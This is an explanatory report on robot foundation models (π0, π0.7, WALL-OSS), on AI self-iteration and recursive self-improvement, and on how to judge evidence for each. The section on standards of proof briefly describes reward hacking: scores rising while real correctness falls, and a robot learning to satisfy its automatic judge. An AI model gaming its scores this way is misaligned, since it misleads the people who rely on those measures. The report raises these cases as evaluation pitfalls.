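# Embodied Intelligence and Self-Iteration in AI: What Has Been Demonstrated and What Remains Unproven

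## What are embodied intelligence and self-iteration, and why do they matter for forecasts?

Embodied intelligence is the ability to perceive, decide and act through a physical or simulated body. A household robot told to put the cups in the dishwasher shows this ability if it finds the cups, grips them without breaking them and notices when one slips. Self-iteration is any process that uses an AI system's own output to improve its answers, its code, its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or its successor. A common example is a coding assistant that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and writes a better version.

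Usage varies, especially for embodiment. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a definition from the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He, who describe an embodied system as one that gathers information, makes decisions and acts through interaction with its environment. The brief's list of possible bodies includes drones, self-driving cars, household appliances and even a "large social simulator" in Wuhan, which makes the term so broad that it excludes very little. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) offers a more useful, narrower reading that emphasizes a closed loop, in which what the machine senses shapes what it does, and its actions change what it senses next. A welding arm that repeats one fixed path barely qualifies. The factory robots described by Hannas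 and colleagues would qualify easily, since they move along the line, build a sports car and then a light truck, and adjust when something changes.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and write code. What it learns is stored in its weights, often many billions of numbers, which change during training but not during ordinary use. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models are the best-known examples, but there are now foundation models for robots too.

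A central concept in robotics is the policy, the program or network that maps what a robot senses (camera images, joint angles, perhaps an instruction in words) to what it does next. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain the main ways to obtain a policy, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp.

In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce movements that people demonstrate, often by controlling the robot remotely while it records its camera images and movements. The policy can drift away from what it was shown. If the gripper slides slightly off an object into a position that no demonstration covered, the policy may not produce a good movement, and the small error can grow. A common remedy is for a person to take over when the robot errs and add the correction to the training data.

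In reinforcement learning, a robot tries movements and receives a score for each outcome, such as 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. Training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. On a real robot, a person, a hand-written rule or a learned detector has to judge each attempt, and someone or something has to put the object back before the next one. This work makes simulation appealing, because a physics program replaces the physical world and many virtual arms can practise at once. But simulators leave out some physical effects, so a policy that grasps well in simulation may still grasp poorly on a real robot.

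### Moravec's paradox and Good's intelligence explosion

Much of the debate still starts from two arguments that are decades older than these systems. One comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recounts that programs of the 1960s proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected such programs to cameras and robot arms. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed altogether, performing much worse than a six-month-old child. Twenty years later, desk-sized computers played grandmaster chess, but a robot that could move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

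Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", a claim now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have evolved to do it efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and in his view humans only seemed good at it because they had no competition. By his rough estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

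Moravec expected robots to catch up with humans despite the paradox. He measured the difficulty in computing power, which was growing fast, so he expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence within fifty years, and robots that could reason by about 2030 to 2040.

The other argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Each step is easy to accept, but whether there would be an explosion depends on how long each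 redesign takes and how much better each new machine is, and the argument does not establish either.

An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), contains both ideas. Good observes that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. He therefore suggests that the hard part is to match the inborn intelligence of a little lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". Getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, and getting from there to a baby Newton only a small percentage extra. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In his plan, animal competence comes first and the self-improving machine grows out of it. Language models write programs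 and prove theorems without first acquiring a lizard's abilities, so it remains open whether self-improvement can go ahead without animal competence.

### Four levels of self-iteration

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on the subject and found that similar terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) are used for very different ambitions. The simplest way to separate these ambitions is by what changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mainly distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the material around it. Adding the single answer below these two levels and the successor model above them gives four levels.

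At the lowest level of self-iteration, the system drafts a single answer, criticises it and revises it. Its weights don't change, so the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

One level up, the system changes its scaffold, which is the code, tools, prompts and memory that turn a model into an agent. An agent is a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal. It might save a note about a mistake, write a new tool, or edit the program that selects which tool to call. Chen and colleagues point out that such changes can accumulate indefinitely. People can also inspect them.

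A deeper form of self-iteration changes the system's weights by training it on material it produced itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind built in 2017. It learned without any record of human games by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat versions of AlphaGo that had already defeated the best human players. A language model can do something similar by writing many worked solutions to problems. A checker discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest.

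At the top level, the system helps make the next model by writing training code, running experiments, choosing data and, at the extreme, designing and training its successor. Systems that do only part of this work also count. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but not self-improving AI, according to Scientific American.

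The levels may also differ in how much improvement they allow. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that while the weights stay frozen, no scaffold can exceed some maximum quality, so unlimited improvement would require changing the weights or the architecture. The paper assumes this ceiling exists, and nobody has measured where it lies. It also warns that frozen weights don't prove a system's improvement is about to level off, because new tools can keep extending what the scaffold can do.

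### Which of these are recursive

Self-iteration is recursive when the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Repetition alone is not enough. AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go using a learning procedure its engineers had written, but it did not become better at designing such procedures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey that shares its title with one by Chen and colleagues, makes the same point about repeated optimisation in general.

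Luo and colleagues give the clearest way to tell the cases apart. They distinguish the learner (the policy that keeps missing the grasp), the learning procedure that trains it, and the improver that revises the procedure. Adding a corrected grasp to the training data improves the learner. Changing the rule that selects which failed grasps to correct may improve the procedure. Let *J*(*P*) be the score that a learner reaches after procedure *P* has trained it, from a fixed starting point and on a fixed budget. The new procedure *P′* is better if

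*J*(*P′*) > *J*(*P*).

Even this is not yet recursion, because whoever thought of the new rule may be no wiser than before. The improver itself must gain. Suppose it has learned something from earlier repairs, and write *I*₀ and *I*₁ for the improver before and after. Give both the same fresh failures *F*, and let each produce a procedure. The requirement is

*J*(*I*₁(*F*)) > *J*(*I*₀(*F*)).

Luo and colleagues also require the improver to use what it has learned to revise itself. The revised improver must outperform both its parent and a revision of the same parent made without that knowledge. An improver that keeps producing better procedures but never changes itself meets neither requirement.

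The level of a change does not determine whether it is recursive. Polishing one answer cannot be recursive in this sense, because nothing carries over to the next task. A scaffold edit can be recursive if it changes the part that writes the edits. New weights can be recursive if they make the model better at producing or judging its own training material. Building the next model, the case Good had in mind, is not recursive if the new model is better at conversation but no better at building models. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows the terms "structural" and "effective" to describe recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective when it yields better successors on comparable budgets under independent assessment. A system can easily have structural recursion without effective recursion.

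### Why forecasts depend on both

How much physical work AI can do depends on embodied intelligence. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, observed that computers might soon automate most of people's informational needs while people still did the construction, repair, cleaning and transport. A forecast of excellent software and poor robots therefore implies rapid change in programming and design, but much slower change on building sites and in hospital wards.

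Self-iteration matters for forecasts because it could affect how fast the rest of AI advances. If people do all the work of improving AI, progress depends on how many researchers there are and how quickly they can run experiments. If AI systems take over a growing share of that work, progress may speed up, and forecasts that extend the old rate will be too slow. The size of the error depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which Good's argument does not specify.

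Fast progress in software does not necessarily carry over to robots at the same speed. A program can test thousands of variants of itself and discard the bad ones. On hardware, as Luo and colleagues stress, testing each variant takes robot time and supervision and causes wear, and restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a broken object.

Some researchers think that progress in AI also depends on robots. Lu and Wang, whom Hannas and colleagues quote in their brief, regard the lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. If they are right, forecasters cannot treat robots as a late application of AI progress, because further progress requires them. The brief lists reasons for this view, such as that agents with real sensors should hallucinate less, but presents them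 as theoretical advantages.

### The standard of proof

A robot video shows that something happened once. Four further facts decide how much to infer from it.

- Was the task or the place new to the robot? A policy can do well by replaying demonstrations from the same kitchen. Researchers call an attempt zero-shot if the robot has had no demonstrations of that particular task and no training on it, but a zero-shot task may still take place in a familiar room.
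- Did a person intervene? Teleoperation settles the matter against autonomy. Resets and corrections are less clear-cut: a person who puts the cup back between attempts does not spoil the claim that the robot learned, but does spoil the claim that it could carry on alone.
- How many trials were there? A robot whose true success rate is only 75% will still succeed ten times in a row about once in eighteen attempts at such a streak (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Over a hundred trials a perfect record would be next to impossible for it.
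- Who ran the trials, and who judged success? Developers choose the objects, the lighting and the moment to stop. An automatic judge has its own blind spots, and if it also supplied the training signal, the robot may have learned to satisfy the judge.

Claims of self-iteration need different questions because the usual evidence for them is a rising score. The score should come from a held-out test, which uses material the system could not see or optimise against while it was improving. Otherwise the rise may be reward hacking, in which the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness, as measured by an outside check, fell.

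The gain should also last. Later changes can undo earlier ones, and Pu and colleagues cite work in which a growing store of saved skills made it harder for the system to find the right one and lowered its performance. The gain should also continue over several rounds, since a single jump is as consistent with a plateau as with steady growth.

The last question is whether the system has become better at making improvements. Few studies test this by comparing the improved system with its earlier version on how well each makes improvements, with the same budget and on problems new to both.

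## How does a robot foundation model turn an instruction into movement?

The instruction "put the cup on the shelf" leaves nearly all of a robot's movement unspecified. The motors need a target angle for every joint and a setting for every gripper, on many robots fifty times a second. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It is a policy, but most of its weights usually come from a model first trained on pictures and text from the web.

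The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats π0 as the reference design. The company Physical Intelligence presented π0 in October 2024, and its April 2026 model, π0.7, keeps the same basic parts and adds several more.

### From pictures and words to tokens

A robot foundation model starts with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Given a photo of a kitchen, a VLM can identify the cup and the shelf. Robot designers want to reuse this ability to match words to objects in images, because robot demonstrations are unlikely to include every kind of cup a person might mention.

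An image encoder divides each camera picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The instruction becomes vectors too, one for each word or piece of a word. All these vectors, called tokens, form one sequence that passes through a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each layer of the transformer updates the tokens with information from other tokens. This can link a patch that shows the cup's handle to the word "cup". In a VLA, this large network is called the backbone.

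The cameras show the arm's posture only roughly, so the model also needs readings from sensors in the joints. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) converts these readings into a token of the same format as the others. The vector of readings has 18 entries, enough for the largest robot in the paper's data, which has two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, the unused entries are zeros.

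The model outputs target positions, and in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) a simple feedback controller drives the motors toward them. The controller compares each target joint angle with the angle the joint's sensor measures, then sets the motor's effort based on the size of the gap and how fast it is changing. If the model specifies a gripper position instead, software first calculates joint angles that would put the gripper there.

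The controller and the model therefore both use the joint sensors. The controller uses them continually to keep the arm on its commanded path, and the model receives fresh readings each time it computes new movements. But the controller has no camera input, so if the cup slides away, it will guide the arm accurately to where the cup used to be.

### Actions as tokens

Early VLAs represented movements in the same format as text. *RT-2* (2023) splits each dimension of an action, such as the sideways movement of the hand, into 256 equal bins, and the model outputs an action as a string of bin numbers. *Physical AI* points out that this requires no change to the VLM's architecture and that robot data and web data can train the network in the same way.

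The open-source model in *OpenVLA* (2024) represents the bins with tokens that replace the 256 least-used entries in its language model's vocabulary. According to *SCALE* (2026), it produces seven tokens for each control step: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The bins span the 1st to 99th percentiles of the training data, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). A few extreme movements therefore don't make every bin coarser.

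Suppose the sideways movement in one step usually lies between 5 cm left and 5 cm right. Each bin is then about 0.4 mm wide, and a movement of 2 cm to the right falls in bin 179, counting from 0. Training makes the model more likely to output that bin's token when given the accompanying image and instruction, just as a language model is trained to predict the next word.

Bins of this width are fine enough for many tasks. Speed is a bigger problem, because the network produces tokens one after another. At seven tokens per command, an arm that takes fifty commands a second would need 350 tokens a second, and two arms would need 700. Physical Intelligence said it gave π0 a different kind of output because VLMs produce discrete language tokens, while dexterous work needs high-frequency motor commands.

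Later work made tokens more practical. A method called FAST compresses a whole stretch of movement at once by describing it as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does with an image, and then giving each common combination a single token. Physical Intelligence claims that FAST lets it train general policies five times faster than earlier models. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, can predict all its action tokens in a single pass. The drawback, according to *Physical AI*, is that the model no longer explicitly represents how the tokens depend on one another. It could combine the reach for a grasp from the left with the wrist angle for a grasp from the right.

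### Flow matching

A network could also skip tokens and output the numbers directly, but this can fail because there is often more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators grasp the cup from the left and half from the right, a network that minimises its squared error will output the average, which may send the gripper into the cup. Flow matching, a variant of the diffusion technique used in many image generators, avoids this averaging. It starts from random numbers and changes them step by step into a movement like the ones people demonstrated.

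In π0, the backbone is PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters (roughly, weights). A separate transformer with about 300 million parameters, the action expert, draws on the backbone's internal results and outputs the movement. Black and colleagues train it to minimise

$$L^{\tau}(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \left\| v_{\theta}(A_t^{\tau}, o_t) - u(A_t^{\tau}|A_t) \right\|^2.$$

- $o_t$ is the observation at time *t*: the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles.
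- $A_t$ is the demonstrated movement, a list of the next 50 commands from that moment on.
- $\tau$ is the flow time, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished movement). It has nothing to do with clock time.
- $A_t^{\tau}$ is a noisy version of the movement. Training makes it by mixing the demonstration with random numbers $\epsilon$, so that $A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\epsilon$.
- $v_{\theta}$ is the network's output, the direction and rate at which the noisy movement should change. The network's weights are $\theta$.
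- $u$ is the correct direction and rate, which training can calculate because it has both the demonstration and the noise.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over demonstrations and over noisy versions of them, whose distributions Black and colleagues call *p* and *q*. The double bars with the exponent 2 give the squared size of the error.

As $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from $\epsilon$ to $A_t$, so the correct $u$ is $A_t - \epsilon$. Black and colleagues print $\epsilon - A_t$, which has the wrong sign for their procedure. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses the correct sign. The error may come from a difference in convention, since some papers, such as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), run flow time from 1 down to 0.

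For example, suppose the demonstrated command is a single number, 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. At $\tau$ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct rate is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Over the remaining 0.75 of flow time, that rate adds 0.9, which brings the mixture from −0.1 to the demonstrated command of 0.8.

When the robot has to act, there is no demonstration. The model draws random numbers $A_t^0$ and repeats the update

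$$A_t^{\tau+\delta} = A_t^{\tau} + \delta\,v_{\theta}(A_t^{\tau}, o_t)$$

ten times with $\delta$ = 0.1. At the start, the numbers fit a grasp from the left about as well as one from the right, and the network's output is a compromise between the two. Once the numbers drift towards the left-hand grasp, the right-hand demonstrations become poor matches for them, and the output points more and more to the left. A different random start may end in the other grasp.

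Ten updates take relatively little time because the observation doesn't change between them. The backbone processes it once, and only the small action expert runs again for each update. On a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 46 milliseconds for processing the observation and 27 for all ten updates. *ScaleVLA*, which scales VLAs to 552 billion parameters, uses the same shortcut with four updates.

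It is less clear that flow matching is better than tokens. π0 did far better than OpenVLA when Black and colleagues trained both on their robot data. But π0 output fifty commands at a time and OpenVLA output one, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from flow matching.

### Action chunks and old information

Those fifty commands are an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the model predicts together and the robot carries out. The idea came from an earlier robot-learning method called ACT, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). One advantage is that the model produces many commands each time it runs.

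A chunk of 50 commands covers one second of motion at 50 commands a second. π0 carries out the first 25 and then computes a new chunk from fresh images. The calculation takes 73 milliseconds on an onboard computer, so the images are more than half a second old by the time the 25th command runs. If the cup slips just after the camera takes those images, the robot will not react for about half a second.

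Computing chunks more often lets the robot act on more recent information, but takes more computation and creates more joins between chunks. If one chunk moves the arm toward a grasp from the left and the next toward one from the right, the arm jerks. A common remedy is to average overlapping chunks, but Black and colleagues found that this made π0 perform worse. They don't give a reason, but averaging two different grasps would bring back the problem that flow matching was supposed to solve.

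π0.7 computes the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one, and takes into account the commands that will run in the meantime. To prepare the model for this, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 12 steps during training, or 240 milliseconds at fifty commands a second. The real calculation takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and 127 in the slowest, on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. The robot then carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 steps, which is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion. This makes the joins smoother, but the commands still can't respond to anything that happened after the latest image.

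### The design of π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Its backbone comes from Gemma 3, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, of which 400 million belong to the image encoder. The action expert has 860 million and needs five flow-matching updates per chunk, half as many as in π0. Up to four cameras supply the pictures: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear.

The current camera images may leave out something important, such as a cup that the arm is hiding from the front camera. π0.7 also receives up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart. The encoder compresses this history into the same number of tokens as a single frame, so it adds little computation for the backbone. Because the frames cover only a few seconds, longer tasks also use a second network with the same architecture, the high-level policy. It keeps a list of the steps so far and issues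 the next one, such as "pick up the cup".

Even a precise step leaves out important details. In an example from Ai and colleagues, "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. π0.7 can therefore also receive subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. For the cup, the wrist-camera image might show the gripper closed around its handle.

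A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, generates these images from the current pictures and the current step. It is based on BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters, and takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 GPUs to produce a set while the arm keeps moving. It generates a new set when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

A subgoal image, which shows a future state of the scene, makes predicting actions much easier because the action model only has to infer the movement that leads from the current image to the future one. Ai and colleagues include subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples. Some are real frames from later in the same recording, and the world model generates the others, so that π0.7 also learns to use imperfect images.

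The last addition lets π0.7 learn from poor data. Its training set includes failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations, which plain imitation would average together with the good ones. Ai and colleagues therefore label each episode with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. They also have people score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake.

With these labels, the model can learn what slow, careless attempts look like without learning to copy them. When the robot is put to work, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length typical of the faster episodes. For the cup, the text might read "Task: put the cup on the shelf. Subtask: pick up the cup. Speed: 1000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Speed is measured in steps, so 1000 means twenty seconds at fifty steps a second.

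Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so π0.7 also works without the labels. Ai and colleagues use this to strengthen the labels' effect by having the model compute each update with and without them and then amplify the difference.

Some evidence suggests that the labels matter. Ai and colleagues trained laundry-folding models on the best 30% of their demonstrations, then on larger shares, and finally on all of them. The models with labels kept improving as the added demonstrations lowered the average quality, while those without labels could get worse. Even when asked for quality 5, though, a model has no good attempt to imitate if every recorded attempt at a task is poor.

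π0.7 also combines both ways of outputting actions. During training, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens, and the action expert learns flow matching. The action expert's errors do not change the backbone's weights, which helps to preserve what the backbone learned from the web. When the robot moves, only the action expert's output counts.

### A slow planner over a fast controller

π0.7 uses a common design in which a slow planner, here called the high-level policy, decides what to do next and a fast controller moves the arm. The design is mainly meant for long tasks. Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, and a controller that receives only "clean the kitchen" has to infer the next step from the current scene. The split also allows more time for reasoning, since the planner can spend a second choosing the next step while the arm finishes the current one.

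The planner can pass on its decision in words. For π0, a VLM broke "bus the table" into commands such as "pick up the napkin". People can read these commands and replace them with better ones. Ai and colleagues talk π0.7 through unfamiliar tasks step by step, then train the high-level policy on those instructions so the robot can do them alone.

Other designs pass on internal features, which can carry more detail than a short command but are hard for people to read. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes GR00T N1.5, another robot foundation model, as two systems connected in this way. A VLM extracts features from the images and text, and a second network turns them into an action chunk. π0 is similarly split into a backbone and an action expert, so planner-controller designs and ordinary VLAs are not clearly distinct.

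A planner helps only if its commands are good and the controller follows them. Black and colleagues compared commands from a human expert with commands from a vision-language model (VLM), over ten trials per task. π0 performed better with both, but improved more with the expert's. A smaller model that was not built from a VLM did not improve overall, because it followed commands poorly.

The planner also has to detect when a step has failed, or it may tell the robot to put down a cup it never picked up. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) criticises existing VLAs and world-action models for offering little planning or checking of progress. It presents a single 8-billion-parameter model that breaks down instructions, produces actions and estimates the task's progress. Its developers compared 13 systems and found that only their own had every ability they listed. They chose the abilities and did the grading,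 so this is weak evidence that the other systems lack them.

### World-action models

Captioned pictures can teach the backbone what a cup looks like, but they contain little about what happens when a gripper pushes one. Video contains much more of this, so world-action models predict what will happen next, often as video, together with the action to take. Researchers hope that a network that can predict how a cup tips or slides will also choose better movements.

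Flow matching works for both predictions, with the training objective applied once to the action chunk and once to a representation of the future images. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* describes two ways to connect them. The network can generate images and actions jointly, so that each influences the other. Alternatively, the action expert can use intermediate results from the visual part, so the network doesn't have to finish generating the images. The paper's own method also changes the starting point, so that the network learns to turn the recent past into the near future.

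A robot model can save a lot of time by not generating a finished image. In π0.7, generating a set of subgoal images takes about ten times as long as the slowest action calculation and needs four chips, while the action model needs one.

π0.7 borrows the idea of predicting the future but keeps its world model separate. The world model can then learn from web videos and image-editing data that contain no robot actions, and the action model can run without it when speed matters more. But the world model can also be wrong. If it draws the cup on the wrong shelf, the action model receives an instruction and a picture that contradict each other, and it may follow the picture.

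## What have these robots done under test, and where do they fail?

Published success rates for robot foundation models usually describe a robot after fine-tuning, which is extra training on demonstrations of the tested task. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Shenzhen company X Square Robot, says that evidence for pretrained vision-language-action models (VLAs) is "almost invariably reported after task-specific finetuning". A good score after fine-tuning is useful to a factory that needs one job done, but it is weak evidence that the robot could follow instructions for a task it wasn't trained on.

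Physical Intelligence and X Square have both tested models without that preparation. Their robots succeeded more than half the time, but failed often enough that someone would have to stay nearby.

### π0.7 on familiar and unfamiliar jobs

Ai and colleagues first tested π0.7 on jobs from its training data, such as making a double espresso, assembling a cardboard box and folding laundry. Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each job. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists overall and completed more items per hour in box building and in folding mixed laundry. Its training data included recordings of the specialists at work, which helped. A version trained without any recordings of robots working on their own did worse on all of these jobs.

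On familiar jobs, π0.7's success rate is often above 90%. It is between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar jobs, or on familiar ones with a robot body that had never done them. Ai and colleagues give most of the individual rates only in charts and don't state how many times the robot attempted each job, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between two jobs is real or due to luck.

The broadest test of instruction following took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Ai and colleagues wrote 14 scenarios, each with three to six consecutive instructions for tidying, moving furniture parts such as drawers, and cleaning up spills. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models, π0.5 and π0.6. The score is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, so a robot that failed only the last instruction of every scenario would complete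 none of them and still score between 67% and 83%.

Two smaller tests checked whether the robot was using the words in its instructions. The first described objects indirectly, such as the thing one would eat soup with. All three models coped with plain wording, but π0.7 did much better than the others with indirect descriptions. The second test contradicted a habit from the training data, which included many episodes of clearing a table, always with rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite with 12 objects, seven of them dishes or utensils. π0.7 largely complied, while the older models struggled. π0.7 also moved food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only the reverse, but it needed the subgoal images from its world model to do so.

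π0.7 could do some short jobs for which nobody had collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer ones were beyond it. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It needed a person to coach it step by step. Once its high-level policy had trained on the coaching from five such jobs, the robot did about as well alone. What it learned from the coach was the order of the steps. The movements themselves came from its earlier training.

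It is unclear how new these jobs were to π0.7, because Ai and colleagues say their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which skills it contains. Similar kitchen appliances, for instance, appear in its videos of people and in data from outside the company. They found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made π0.7 much worse at unfamiliar short jobs, while removing a random fifth did far less damage. This fits their view that the model recombines pieces of its training data. Whether a skill is new or recombined may not matter to a user, but it matters for forecasting, because recombination will fail wherever a piece is missing.

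### A shirt, an unfamiliar arm and ten human operators

In its most striking result, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, on which Physical Intelligence had collected no shirt-folding data. That data came mostly from light, table-mounted arms, while UR5e arms are longer, heavier industrial machines. The model also changed its technique. People using the light arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e arms π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

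For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged about 375 hours of remote-control experience. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before, and each made three attempts without a practice run. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and earned 90.9% of the available points. π0.7, with subgoal images, succeeded in 80% and earned 85.6%.

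A success rate of 80.6% isn't possible with 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%, so either the count or the rate is slightly off. More importantly, 24 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%, and the number of attempts by the robot is not stated, so the data can't rule out a large gap in either direction.

The people in the comparison were also steering an awkward machine from a distance, on their first three tries. People folding a shirt with their own hands would presumably do far better. The test does support the claim that a skill can transfer from a cheap arm that is easy to steer to an industrial one that is hard to steer. This is useful because nobody has to record all the demonstrations again on the industrial arm.

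### WALL-OSS-1.0 and its 312 tasks

In November 2026, X Square announced WALL-OSS-1.0 and reported that the model had completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on physical robots. According to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026), the tasks included handling unknown objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. Evaluators chose the tasks, and the model received no demonstrations or fine-tuning for any of them.

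The rate matches 172 successes, if the robot tried each task once. The usual 95% margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.551 \times 0.449}{312}} \approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The success rate on tasks of this kind would lie between roughly 50% and 61%. If the robot tried each task several times, the margin would shrink by less than the larger number of attempts suggests, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together.

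The margin of error accounts only for chance, and the choice of tasks probably affects the result more. Someone choosing 312 tasks for a robot with two grippers and a table will tend to choose ones it might conceivably do. Exame gives a related warning against reading 55.1% as the chance that the robot would carry out any given instruction in a home or a warehouse.

X Square published a second comparison, in which its model, without fine-tuning, earned a combined score 70.8% higher than that of π0.5 after fine-tuning on multiple tasks (ifanr, *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗*, 2026). This is a relative difference, so the scores could be about 51 and 30, or 85 and 50. π0.5 was also an older model, since Physical Intelligence had released π0.7 seven months earlier.

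X Square attributes the result to including robot movements from the start of training. According to ifanr, WALL-OSS-1.0 learned from pictures, text and movements together, rather than having movements added to a finished vision-language model, and received its action expert in a second stage. The explanation is plausible, since a model trained first on pictures and text has to learn late how the word "cup" relates to the feel of gripping one. But we can't tell from a single success rate whether this change was responsible, because the new model also differs from older ones in its data.

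In the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, X Square's older model reached high levels of progress on several of 17 real-robot tasks without fine-tuning, including one with a deformable object it had not trained on. After fine-tuning, it averaged 60.5% task progress on 15 tasks. Task progress gives partial credit, so this figure is not directly comparable with the new model's 55.1% without fine-tuning, which is a different measure.

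A robot's task progress can be much higher than its success rate. Ai and colleagues score toasting a bagel out of seven points, from opening the toaster oven to putting the toast on a plate. A robot that always toasts the bagel but always drops it on the way to the plate would score 86% for task progress and have a success rate of zero.

### Work in warehouses and homes

X Square has also put robots to work for customers. X Square Robot (2026) reports that a system running another of its models, WALL-B, already operates on a live parcel-sorting line. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the system publicly sorted 10,000 parcels in 5 hours, 14 minutes and 1 second, an average of one every 1.88 seconds.

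A public run of more than five hours is better evidence than a short video because nobody can edit out the failures. This one showed endurance with parcels of varied size, shape and material. The company did not report the figures a warehouse manager would ask for first: how many parcels went to the wrong place, how many robots shared the work and how often a person stepped in. Without the number of robots, the speed can't be compared with a human sorter's.

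WALL-OSS-1.0 now does similar work for a logistics customer that X Square has not named. Exame reports that the job includes turning parcels over and lining up their barcodes, and that X Square fine-tuned the model for it. The parcel line is therefore evidence that a robot can work reliably at a single job after preparation, while the 312 tasks are evidence that it has a fair chance at a job nobody prepared it for. These reports don't mention any customer that has bought the second ability.

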